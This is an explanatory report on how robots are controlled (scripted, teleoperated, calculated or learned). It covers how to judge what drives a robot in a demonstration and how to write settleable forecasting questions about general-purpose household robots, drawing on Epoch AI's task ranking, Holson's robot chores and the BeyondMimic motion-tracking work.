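# Learned Robot Control, Scripted Demonstrations and Forecasts of General-Purpose Robots

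## Scripts, remote operators and learned controllers: the background

Robot control is the branch of engineering that deals with how a robot's motors get their instructions. A robot, whether a factory arm or a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person), has motors at its joints, sensors that take measurements, and a controller, which consists of a computer and its software. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, explains in its technical manual for inspectors that the sensors send signals to the computer, which sends command signals to the arm and to the gripper or welding torch at its end.

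Some of a robot's sensors measure the robot itself, such as the angle of each joint. Others, such as cameras and touch sensors in the fingertips, measure its surroundings. The controller reads the sensors, works out what the motors should do next, and then reads the sensors again, since by then the robot has moved. Engineers call this feedback. A thermostat uses feedback because it responds to the room's temperature, while a heater on a timer runs for an hour whether the room is warm or cold. Almost every robot has feedback about its own body. If a joint lags behind its target angle, the controller sends more power to the motor. Many robots have little or no feedback about their surroundings, and will close the gripper even if somebody has taken the part away.

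Roboticists call the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement a policy. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, describes a controller with three layers in its post *Introducing Helix 02*. A slow layer interprets the scene and instructions given in words. A second layer uses camera images, touch readings and joint positions to set a target position for every joint 200 times a second. The lowest layer turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. The company filmed the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, which at these rates comes to 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of motor commands.

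### Where a movement comes from

A movement can come from a script, from a calculation, from a person at the controls or from a trained model.

In scripted motion, people or planning software fix the movement in advance and the robot replays it. The standard example is the welding arm. Rivière and Denain (2026) mention an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI. A trained worker usually enters the script by moving the arm through its task with a teach pendant, a handheld controller.

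The second source is a physical model of the robot, from which the controller calculates each movement as it goes. In a simple example, a self-balancing scooter's sensors measure how far the rider has tipped, and its computer calculates how hard the wheels must turn to get back under the rider. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum*, an engineering post about the humanoid Atlas, describes a far more elaborate version called model predictive control. The software contains equations for how the robot's actions change its position and speed. Starting from the robot's measured state, it uses these equations to predict where possible actions over the next few moments would lead, and selects those that come closest to the goal. It then repeats the process with new measurements. If the equations are wrong, the predictions are wrong too, and Atlas usually falls over.

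Teleoperation is remote control by a person in real time. A radio-controlled toy car is a simple example. A much more complex one is a live demonstration announced by Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot. A surgeon at a console in Sunnyvale, California, would control a robot in Atlanta, where a second surgeon would stand by. Because the operator watches and makes the decisions, a teleoperated robot can look very capable while its own software does little more than pass on movements.

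A learned policy gets its behaviour from training, either on recorded examples or by trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A script for folding towels would miss the corner nearly every time, because no two towels land in the same heap. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, a large mathematical function, until it turns camera images of a crumpled towel into hand movements that fold it. Figure reports that the lowest layer of its controller is a neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

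Real robots often mix these. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* explains how an earlier Atlas ran an obstacle course using a library of jumps and vaults that engineers had prepared ahead of time. The choice of stunts was scripted, but the placing of the feet was not, because the robot used model predictive control to fit each jump to what its depth camera picked up. If someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas found it and jumped there, but if they moved it much further, Atlas stopped.

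A robot can combine learned and scripted behaviour. In motion tracking, for example, a robot learns by trial and error in simulation to follow a given reference movement, such as a dance, without falling. It learns to balance, but the dance itself is fixed. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at the chip company Nvidia, calls the result a "blind gymnast", according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The robot performs the routine well until something, such as a kerb or a small child, gets in the way. A company can therefore truthfully say that its robot uses AI even if the robot doesn't respond to its surroundings.

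### Why scripts work so well in factories

The OSHA manual notes that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant. Factories work hard to keep them constant, using clamps to hold each car frame in the same position and barriers to keep people out of the way. This leaves the robot with little to perceive, so a camera and a clever program would mostly add cost and new ways to fail.

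The method has spread widely. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than double the total seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China. According to *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, a Yeni Şafak newspaper report on the same figures, 59% of the new robots were for handling parts and tending other machines, and 16% were for welding and soldering.

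Most industrial robots run fixed routines. Rivière and Denain give no exact share, but they exclude "the large majority" of deployed industrial robots from their assessment of autonomous machines because those robots follow scripts or human operators. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* describes the usual factory robot as a machine that stays in one place and does one task forever. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), following the International Organization for Standardization, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", so a machine with no camera or learned component qualifies. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 a year by 2029, which could happen without any robot becoming more general.

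Scripts handle change poorly. A new car model or a part that arrives at a different angle requires new programming, which a large car plant can spread over thousands of identical frames and a small workshop can't. Rivière and Denain think more general robots might open automation to those smaller operations, though they also report the opposing view that manufacturers have already given the routine work to machines and the thinking to people, leaving few jobs for a more dexterous robot. Either way, a learned robot that does one task in one place is competing with scripts under the conditions where scripts work best, and Rivière and Denain say purpose-built machinery will beat it there. The learned robot would be worth having if it could cope with objects and places it wasn't trained on.

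### Locomotion, navigation and manipulation

Locomotion is moving the robot's body by walking, running or rolling, without falling over. Navigation is getting from one place to another, which requires some kind of map and a way to avoid obstacles. Manipulation is moving or changing objects by contact, as in grasping, folding or inserting.

Navigation is more mature than locomotion or manipulation. Robots already deliver food in several cities and carry goods around warehouses. Locomotion has improved quickly. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, while the fastest entrant a year earlier took more than 20. Manipulation works commercially in some warehouses, where the owner can design the surroundings to suit the robot, but it becomes less reliable the further a task moves from those conditions.

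Part of the reason is the margin for error. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can safely be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. If a gripper's fingers open to 9 cm and the glass is 7 cm wide, there is 1 cm to spare on each side. If the error is larger than that, a finger knocks the glass over.

Handling objects also requires controlling force. A robot that crosses a room correctly touches only the floor, and, as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." If a gripper presses too lightly on a glass, the glass slips, and if it presses too hard, the glass breaks. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when a hand closes on them, and the first two change shape. A controller for a robot that handles things therefore has to predict how the objects will behave as well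 as the robot, whereas a controller for a dancing robot only has to predict the robot.

Boston Dynamics used a very simple model of Atlas for parkour and dance, little more than the robot's total centre of mass and its inertia. To make Atlas pick up a 7.5 kg plank and jump while carrying it, the engineers had to model the motion of every joint and the forces between the robot and the plank. Even that model covers only a stiff object of known weight. Nobody has comparably good equations for a heap of laundry, which is one reason the field has turned to learning. Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* reports that Boston Dynamics now trains Atlas by trial and error in simulation to lift a refrigerator. The company's engineers say the hardest part is adapting to whatever version of the fridge the robot meets in reality.

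Hands are also hard to replicate. A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has some 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. Some robot hands have as many joints or more. Some have thousands of tiny touch sensors in a fingertip, but these sensors don't yet stand up to heavy use, and no robot hand comes close to the human combination of movement and touch.

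It is now less clear how much a robot's lack of touch matters. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who published a list of manipulation challenges in 2025, assumed that a robot would need to sense force to use a key or spread peanut butter. The start-up Physical Intelligence managed both tasks without force sensing, by training on more demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras can do. This counts against the view that manipulation must wait for better hands. But Understanding AI reports that the robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

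### The forecasting problem

A video of a robot shows how it moves but not what controls it. In 2024, for example, Tesla's humanoid Optimus served drinks at a company event, apparently under remote control, and in 2026 humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree did backflips on a Beijing stage without a remote operator.

A humanoid shape makes people more likely to overestimate a robot. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who watch a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person could do, "which is not true". He adds that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money.

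When a person does a backflip, we can reasonably assume that they can also open a door and carry a tray, because gymnasts learn those skills as small children, long before the backflip. The same assumption is unreliable for robots, because each skill may come from a different program, or from no program at all, and the order of difficulty is different. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can may be very hard for a machine that performs acrobatics, and that people, himself included, are poor judges of what is impressive in robotics.

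Some of this testimony comes from companies with a commercial interest. Agility's robots move boxes in warehouses, so Hurst has reason to play down a rival's dance, and Physical Intelligence sells manipulation. But Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, makes the same complaint about household robots in Jacobs's article *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, calling the step from laundry videos to a butler who can do everything "a big extrapolation". And whoever makes the argument, if a fixed routine is enough to produce a dance, then a dance can't be strong evidence of anything more.

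A backflip shows that a robot has strong motors and working balance control, neither of which could be assumed a few years ago. It gives very little evidence about whether the same robot could fold a sheet in a house it has never been in.

A forecaster therefore has to work through several steps in order before assigning a probability from such material. The first is to write a question that a stranger could settle by looking something up, since people will still dispute "will robots be able to do housework?" after the date has passed. The forecaster then has to find out what controlled the robot in the demonstration and, if it was a learned policy, how its makers trained it. The success rate is worth reading only after that, because the meaning of 95% depends on whether a person stepped in when the robot got stuck. The next steps are to check whether the skill works in a new kitchen or with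 an unfamiliar towel, and then how far it remains from work that a customer pays for. Progress in language models is the obvious comparison for the speed of progress in robotics, and it also affects robotics, since by late 2026 general language models had begun to control robot arms directly.

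## Choosing a forecasting question that can be settled

"When will general-purpose robots arrive?" can't be answered until someone defines "general-purpose robot." Even a welding arm is "multipurpose" under the standard definition of an industrial robot, so by that standard general-purpose robots arrived decades ago. If the term means a robot that can do everything a hired housekeeper does, it may not exist for decades.

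The forecasts of Wang Xingxing, founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, show how much a forecast depends on the test used to settle it. He predicts a "ChatGPT moment" for robots, a breakthrough like the one chatbots had in late 2022. Yicai's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025) reports that in August 2025 he meant a humanoid that could hand a bottle of water to someone sitting in a crowd in an unfamiliar place. By November, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025), he wanted a humanoid that could carry out about 80% of the tasks people gave it, in speech or writing, in an unfamiliar setting. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 he expected this to take two to three years at best and up to ten at worst.

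Wang Xingxing replaced a single errand with most of housework in his second forecast, so its later date doesn't show that he had become more pessimistic over the year. He did become more optimistic in October 2026, when he moved the date up to one or two years away because OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had impressed him. Those two dates can be compared, because TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) gives the same 80% test as before.

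Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) has the fullest version of that test, in which a robot must complete roughly 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, with only voice or text instructions. This is better than most definitions, but two honest judges could still disagree about whether a robot had passed. A robot that does eight chores perfectly and can't begin the other two completes 80% of tasks. So does a robot that fails at every chore one time in five, though most owners would much rather have the first robot, since they'd know which chores to do themselves. If a tester tries ten chores in each of ten homes, a robot that manages eight chores in eight of the homes, and nothing in the other two, passes with 64 successes out of 100. Whoever picks the chores can also make the test easy ("bring me that cup") or nearly impossible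 ("change the duvet cover").

Wang He, the founder of the robot maker Galbot, also predicts a "ChatGPT moment", in 2028. In his version, according to Infobae's *Qué es el momento ChatGPT para los robots* (2026), robots do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training. A robot that was trained at length on each of a hundred chores and could then do them in any home might meet Wang Xingxing's condition, which is about where robots can work, but not Wang He's, which is about how much preparation they need.

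### What a definition has to fix

A definition of a general-purpose robot that a stranger could apply has to specify which tasks the robot does and where, how often it succeeds, how fast it works, how much human help and preparation it needs, what it costs, and how many such robots are in use. A good question can leave some of these open, but its writer should do so on purpose.

Rivière and Denain's assessment for Epoch AI is a good example of the detail a forecasting question needs. In their version of laundry folding, the robot must handle T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters. It may take up to ten times as long as an average person, and the result must satisfy an average person. Clothes that it would have to unbutton first don't count. For furniture assembly, they require that the robot hasn't trained on the model of furniture it builds, because otherwise a company could train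 its robot on one dressing table for months.

People who write questions for forecasting platforms have to deal with such details too, because people have a stake in the answer. Manifold, where users bet play money, has a question titled *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*. The robots must be able to do household tasks, and the question lists 15 eligible ones, including cooking a meal, changing a toddler's nappy and walking a dog. The robot must also work with no person "in the loop", and somebody with no technical background must be able to set it up. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid for the home, and the question's author ruled that Neo didn't qualify because people would mostly control it remotely.

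Careless wording can make a question's terms differ from its title. The market in Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* resolves to yes if Optimus "or another humanoid robot" is on sale to the general public before the end of 2026, with Tesla as the source that verifies it. Read literally, this includes any company's humanoid, and Rivière and Denain list a price of $13,500 for Unitree's G1. Yet traders put the chance at 17%, presumably because they expected the organisers to follow the title. Forecasters therefore have to predict how the organisers will interpret the question as well as which robots will be on sale. The market also has no test of ability, so a humanoid that could only stand and wave would count.

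Question writers like sales figures and prices because they are easy to look up. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) is about humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Somebody will probably publish a number, but it will include robots that their owners no longer use. Other questions combine a price with an ability. Manifold's *Will the least expensive home humanoid robot cost less than $5,000* resolves to yes only if a robot is cheap, clearly humanoid, on sale to ordinary consumers and able to tidy a typical home, all by the end of 2028. A no could mean that robots still can't tidy, or that they tidy well but cost $6,000.

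Another approach is to choose one hard task to stand for the rest. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* is about a robot that can change a baby's nappy reliably, safely and without assistance. The task is a good stand-in for dexterity and trust, although a robot could be useful for most housework long before parents trusted it with a baby. Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox* is about a Lego set of more than 5,000 pieces, which the robot must unpack and build from the manual in one continuous attempt. The set must be previously unreleased, which rules out rehearsal. But a single success on video is enough, and the manufacturer can supply the video, so a robot that had failed many times off camera could still settle the question.

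The choice of test can move the forecast by a decade or more. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. A much smaller group's median date for a nappy-changing robot was 2040.

### Epoch AI's ranking of 14 tasks

In a February 2026 ranking, Rivière and Denain rated robots task by task and avoided the word "general". They picked economically important tasks that use skills likely to carry over to other work and that robots had attempted often enough to judge. For each task, they took the best robot, whatever its shape, and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects. They then placed each task in one of five stages.

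| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
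| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a limited area or on a limited scale | Take a person through a large building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items; inspect things underwater |

None of the six household tasks had got beyond the lab. The ranking probably makes robots look slightly more capable than they are, since it leaves out chores that nobody has attempted. It also doesn't describe any single machine. For example, the warehouse arm that picks items for Amazon can barely move from its spot, and the underwater vehicles don't need hands.

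Some placements depend heavily on how the task is defined. Rivière and Denain found more demonstrations of cooking than of furniture assembly, but put both at the bottom. One reason is that their cooking task includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no one had tried with a robot. Cooking would have ranked higher if the task had been something easier, such as grilling pre-cut meat, because chefs already use a robot arm for that. The start-up Dyna Robotics has folded towels for paying customers, but those towels are all much alike, so laundry as a whole stayed at "validated in lab". A headline about robots folding laundry commercially and a report that they can't yet do so could therefore both be accurate.

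The stages also don't specify how much human help a robot may need. Amazon's arm calls a person when it meets an item it can't handle, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot to the right container. Both count as production deployment, which is fair because a warehouse has staff nearby. Needing such help would be a serious drawback in the home of someone who bought a robot because they can't do the chores themselves.

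### Holson's chores

In September 2025, Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 chores that challenge robots' manipulation skills. He grouped them into five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. He chose chores that required abilities that robots trained on human demonstrations mostly lacked at the time, such as a sense of touch, control of individual fingers and precision finer than one to three centimetres.

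Holson worded the tasks carefully. The T-shirt had to start inside out in a wad and end up reasonably well folded. The peanut butter jar had to start and end closed, and the robot should cut the sandwich in half. The window needed three good sprays and had to finish without streaks, and the paper towels had to start on the roll. To win, a team had to send in one uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. He let his readers decide by poll whether arms bolted to a table could enter, and he reserved the right to make arbitrary decisions.

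The rules did not specify a success rate, require the robot to work anywhere it had not practised, or limit its practice.

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. In December 2025, about three and a half months after he published the list, Physical Intelligence announced that it had done ten of them. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that the team further trained its existing robot foundation model (a model trained on broad robot data) on each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, which people collected by remotely controlling the robot. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, according to Understanding AI.

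The robots had an average success rate of 52% across the chores and completed 72% of the average task. Under Holson's rules, this was a triumph, which is reasonable because he wanted to find out what was possible at all, but other questions about the same result have different answers.

| Question, as of the end of 2025 | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has a robot made a peanut butter sandwich on its own? | Yes | Physical Intelligence filmed it |
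| Has a robot peeled an orange? | Depends | It used a metal tool, which Holson's rules forbid |
| Do robots do these chores in at least 90% of attempts? | No | The average was 52% |
| Do they need less than four times a person's time? | No, for almost all | They took four to ten times as long |
| Can a robot do them without practising each one? | No | People recorded hours of examples for each task |
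| Can the robot that used a key open other locks? | Not shown | Rivière and Denain found no such demonstration |

A team can film a robot succeeding at a task even if its success rate is far below 90%. If a robot succeeds in 52% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.48⁵, or about 97%, so the team can almost certainly get a good video in an afternoon. A question that one video can settle is therefore mostly about whether a robot can ever do the task, and it will usually resolve to yes long before a question about reliability does.

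Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks rather than ten, and the extra one may be the orange, which the company didn't count. The "under nine hours" of preparation was enough only because the company had already collected a great deal of other robot data. When the team gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier training on robots, it failed at every task and completed only 9% of each task on average. A question that limits preparation has to specify whether that earlier data counts.

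The key task best shows why wording matters. In Holson's original version, somebody drops a ring of keys into the robot's hand, and the robot must put the right key into the lock without setting the ring down. Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the key up from a table and claimed the gold medal. In January 2026, Holson listed a stricter version in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* as still unclaimed. In that version, the robot must catch the keys in one hand and unlock the door without using the other. The original text didn't ban using a second hand because Holson had pictured how a person uses a key and hadn't thought to exclude other methods a robot might use.

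Three other tasks from the first list were unclaimed then: going through a self-closing push door, hanging up a dress shirt and peeling an orange without a tool. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the shirt's sleeve. The orange task has probably been claimed since. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported in April that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence had with a tool. Its robot was also 25% faster at the key task, exactly the margin Holson requires for a new record.

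### The harder list

Holson's second list, also from January 2026, has another 15 tasks. Among other things, the robot must catch a thrown egg, fry an egg and slide it onto a plate, hammer in a nail until the head is flush with the wood, make a bed, put on a duvet cover, turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding, and get into a car and fasten the seat belt. Holson worded some tasks in response to critics. Several readers had complained that the robots in the cleaning videos waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so the new cleaning task is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

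He no longer requires videos to run at normal speed, because he gave up on getting robot companies to post such videos. Videos still can't have cuts. The ten-fold time limit still applies, so a judge now has to work out how much a company has sped up its footage.

In late summer 2026, more than seven months after the list appeared, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks. Extrapolating from the first list would have suggested that most of the second would be done by then. But an unclaimed medal is weak evidence that robots can't do a task, since the companies may not have tried. Physical Intelligence called its attempt on the first list a side project. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported from the games in Beijing that the humanoids broke sprinting records but had trouble hammering nails.

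Making a bed is on Holson's second list and is also part of Rivière and Denain's "tidy a bedroom". They rated tidying as validated in the lab, partly because a Physical Intelligence robot had made beds in homes it hadn't trained in, though often not at the first try. Holson's version, which requires a top sheet, a bottom sheet, a comforter and decorative pillows in a single take, was unclaimed in the same year.

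### A sample question

The following question fixes most of what these examples leave open:

> By 31 December 2028, will one robot system succeed in at least 90% of trials across ten household tasks named in advance, in 20 homes not used in its training, without human help and taking at most four times as long as a person?

The tasks come from Epoch AI's and Holson's lists: load and start a dishwasher, wipe up a spill on a counter, wash a greasy pan, make a sandwich, fold a basket of basic laundry, make a bed, put away loose items in a bedroom, take out the rubbish, water the plants and clean a window. Each needs a starting state and a finished state, as in Holson's list. For example, the rubbish bag starts in an indoor bin and must end up, closed and unbroken, in an outdoor one.

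One trial of each task in each home makes 200 trials, and the robot needs 180 successes. Because the 90% applies to the total, a robot could fail at one task every time and still pass if it never failed at the other nine. Requiring 90% on each task separately would be stricter, but with only 20 trials per task, luck would matter too much. A robot with a true success rate of 90% on every task would succeed in fewer than 18 of the 20 trials on about a third of the tasks.

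"One robot system" means the same hardware and software throughout, though the software can contain several trained models as long as the robot switches between them by itself. Physical Intelligence's chores wouldn't qualify, since the company used a fixed robot for some and a mobile one for others. "No human help" means that a trial fails if anyone touches the robot, resets an object or takes over remotely. The residents may tell or show the robot where things belong, as Rivière and Denain allow for tidying, but nobody may collect training data in the home. If a person makes the bed in four minutes, the robot has 16 minutes.

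The question deliberately leaves out price and the number of robots in use because it is about what robots can do. Adding a price would cause the same trouble as in the $5,000 question. A prototype that costs half a million dollars could pass, and a yes answer wouldn't mean that anyone could buy such a robot.

Anyone may run the test, including the robot's maker, but they must publish the result of every trial, with uncut video. If nobody has published such a test by the deadline, the answer is no, even if some robot could have passed. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both whether a robot will be good enough by the end of 2028 and whether anyone will have run 200 trials in other people's homes.

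## Finding out what controls the robot in a demonstration

A robot in a video may be autonomous in some aspects of a movement but not in others, so it helps to ask three questions. Who or what chose the goal, such as handing a drink to a particular guest? Who or what chose the path the arms and legs take? And what keeps the robot upright while it moves?

The answer to each can be a live person, a script or a learned policy. It can also be a calculation from a physical model, though in humanoids that mostly applies to balance.

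In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid robot copies a human operator's body position, according to Understanding AI. When the operator raises an arm, the robot does too, so a live person chooses both the goal and the movement. But the operator can't feel the robot start to tip over, so a learned policy keeps it balanced.

### How a robot learns a dance

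*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of motion tracking for Unitree's G1, a humanoid that many laboratories buy. *Science Robotics* published the work in August 2026.

First, somebody records a person moving, usually with motion capture, which measures the positions of the performer's body parts many times a second. Liao and colleagues used a public collection of 40 recordings of people sprinting, dancing, crawling and fighting, each several minutes long. Cheaper sources also work. Internet Info Agency's *Researchers Develop New Framework to Teach Three Robots Dynamic Movements* (2026) reports that ZEST, a method from Boston Dynamics and the Robotics and AI Institute, can learn from ordinary single-camera video and from animations that ignore physics.

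Software then fits the recording to the robot's body, since a G1 doesn't have a dancer's proportions. If the software just copied a person's joint angles, a hand that had rested on a table might end up above or inside it. OmniRetarget, which won the best paper award at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, deals with this by preserving how the body relates to objects and the ground, even if the pose changes a little, as IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions* explains.

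Next, the robot practises in simulation. At each moment the policy receives the joint positions and speeds from that point in the recording, an estimate of how far the robot's torso has strayed from its place, the readings from the robot's own sensors, and the policy's previous command. It then outputs a new target for every joint. The simulation scores the result with a reward built from terms like this one:

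> score = exp(−e / σ²)

Here e is the average squared distance between selected parts of the robot's body and their positions in the recording, and σ is a tolerance that the researchers choose. If σ is 30 cm and the body parts are about 10 cm out of place, the score is exp(−0.01/0.09), or 0.89. At 30 cm out of place it is 0.37, and at 60 cm it is 0.02. The score can't go below zero, so in a bad moment the robot loses at most that moment's reward.

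Liao and colleagues add up four such scores, for the position, orientation, speed and rotation speed of the body parts. They then subtract penalties for pushing a joint to its limit, for jerky commands and for parts of the body hitting each other.

The reward has no term for balance, but the robot learns to balance because the simulation ends the attempt if the torso's height or tilt, or the height of a hand or foot, differs too much from the recording. A robot that falls two seconds into a three-minute dance gets no reward for the rest of it. To make the skill work on a real floor, the researchers vary the friction, the calibration of the joints and the position of the torso's centre of mass, and shove the simulated robot at random.

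They also start more of the attempts just before the moments when the robot tends to fail. Without this, the robot was still failing at a cartwheel in one dance after 30,000 rounds of training, but with it, the robot could complete the whole dance after 8,000.

Finally, the researchers copy the trained policy to the real robot, where it runs on the G1's own processor and makes each decision in less than a thousandth of a second. Liao and colleagues trained on about two and a half hours of human movement in total and ran 30 clips of it on real robots.

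This is why only the balance is learned, not the dance. The policy gets no information about its surroundings, so Jim Fan's "blind gymnast" would dance into a chair on the stage. If someone shoved the robot sideways, the targets for its limbs would shift with it, and it could keep dancing without lunging back to where it was. This comes from how the researchers define the targets, not from presence of mind.

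The human-like style also comes from the recording. When 77 viewers compared the G1's walking and running under BeyondMimic with the same movements under Unitree's built-in controller, they judged BeyondMimic's more natural about 71% of the time. A viewer can therefore take a natural gait as a sign that somebody trained the robot on human movement, but can learn little from it about what else the robot can do.

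In one test, the robot performed Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration five times in a row. A person switched the controller by hand to make the robot repeat the movement, but a viewer who saw only the robot might think it had decided to celebrate again.

### What the diffusion model adds

With tracking alone, someone has to supply a recording of every movement. Liao and colleagues added a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until it has generated something. Image generators make pictures this way, and BeyondMimic's model generates a short stretch of the robot's future, including the motor commands and the positions they should lead to. It learns from recordings of the tracking policies running.

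The researchers can steer the predicted movement while the model is generating it. They write the goal as a function to minimize, and at each step they nudge the prediction in the direction that lowers the function's value. For joystick control, the function is half the squared difference between the robot's predicted velocity and the velocity the person requests, added up over the prediction. For obstacle avoidance, its value rises as any part of the robot's body gets close to an object. The same model can handle both goals without further training, and Liao and colleagues also used it to fill in missing parts of a movement.

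This changes who chooses the movement. The person with the joystick sets a direction and speed, and the learned model works out the steps. But the movements still come from the recorded skills, and the model sometimes gets stuck repeating one of them. It also looks only 0.64 seconds ahead, long enough to place a foot but far too short to plan a route through a house.

A video of this system avoiding obstacles could easily mislead, because external motion-capture equipment in the room supplied the positions of the robot and the obstacles. In the 2025 version, the model also ran on a separate computer. The video shows that the robot can step around a chair if other equipment measures the chair's position.

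Some learned policies use the robot's own cameras. The humanoid maker Booster Robotics (2026) describes a football policy that takes in camera images, estimates where the ball is even when something briefly hides it, and moves to kick it. The company reports that about 90% of kicks from the front part of the field succeed. The researchers set the goal by rewarding good kicks, but nobody recorded the particular run-up the robot makes.

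### The questions applied to well-known demonstrations

| Demonstration | What chose the goal? | What chose the movement? | What keeps the robot upright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas parkour and dance routines | Script | Script, adjusted by calculation | Calculation |
| Unitree at the 2025 Spring Festival Gala | Script | Script | Learned policy or calculation |
| Unitree at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala | Script | Script | Learned policy |
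| Tiangong Ultra, 100 metres in 8.86 seconds | Script (run to the finish) | Probably a learned policy | Probably a learned policy |
| Optimus serving drinks, 2024 | Live person, apparently | Live person, apparently | Probably the robot's own software |
| BeyondMimic, following a recording | Script | Script | Learned policy |
| BeyondMimic, steered by joystick | Live person | Learned policy | Learned policy |
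| Booster's football player | Script (kick the ball) | Learned policy | Learned policy |

Boston Dynamics' Atlas routines, with their library of prepared stunts and calculated balance, are now mainly of historical interest because the field has changed methods. The survey *Evolution of humanoid locomotion control*, by Gu, Shi and colleagues, describes a shift from physical models to reinforcement learning in simulation, and now to generative models such as diffusion. Boston Dynamics made the same change, as its part in ZEST shows. A backflip looks much the same under either method, but adding a new stunt took much more work under the older one. Engineers had to prepare each stunt and check that their simplified equations could handle it, whereas a motion-tracking team can feed a new recording into the same training program.

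Unitree's robots have appeared on the Spring Festival Gala, China's televised Lunar New Year show. In 2025 they walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. In 2026 they did backflips in a martial arts routine alongside human performers and, according to Understanding AI, had no remote operators. The exact timing that makes such a show impressive is also a sign of a script, since robots that each chose their own movements would have nothing to keep them in step.

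RoboHorizon's *Unitree's New AI Policy Teaches Humanoid Robots to Breakdance* (2026) calls the 2026 performance single-purpose and "overfitted", meaning that training fitted the policy so closely to one routine that it would be useless for others. There is less evidence about the 2025 robots, whose balance could have come from training or from calculation. In either case, the improvement was in the robots' motors and balance, and people chose the movements in both years.

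Unitree has since worked on making its policies less narrow. In *OmniXtreme*, a project with Unitree, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy that performs many extreme movements on real robots, including consecutive flips and breakdancing. A robot with such a policy could do a different routine every night, but someone would still have to give it each routine, so the answers for it in the table would be the same as for the 2026 gala.

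The sprint is harder to classify. A robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in a semi-final in Beijing, and AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that the same model won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds. Humanoid Guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* notes that Reuters' report of the semi-final did not specify how autonomous the robot was, what controlled it or how the organisers timed it.

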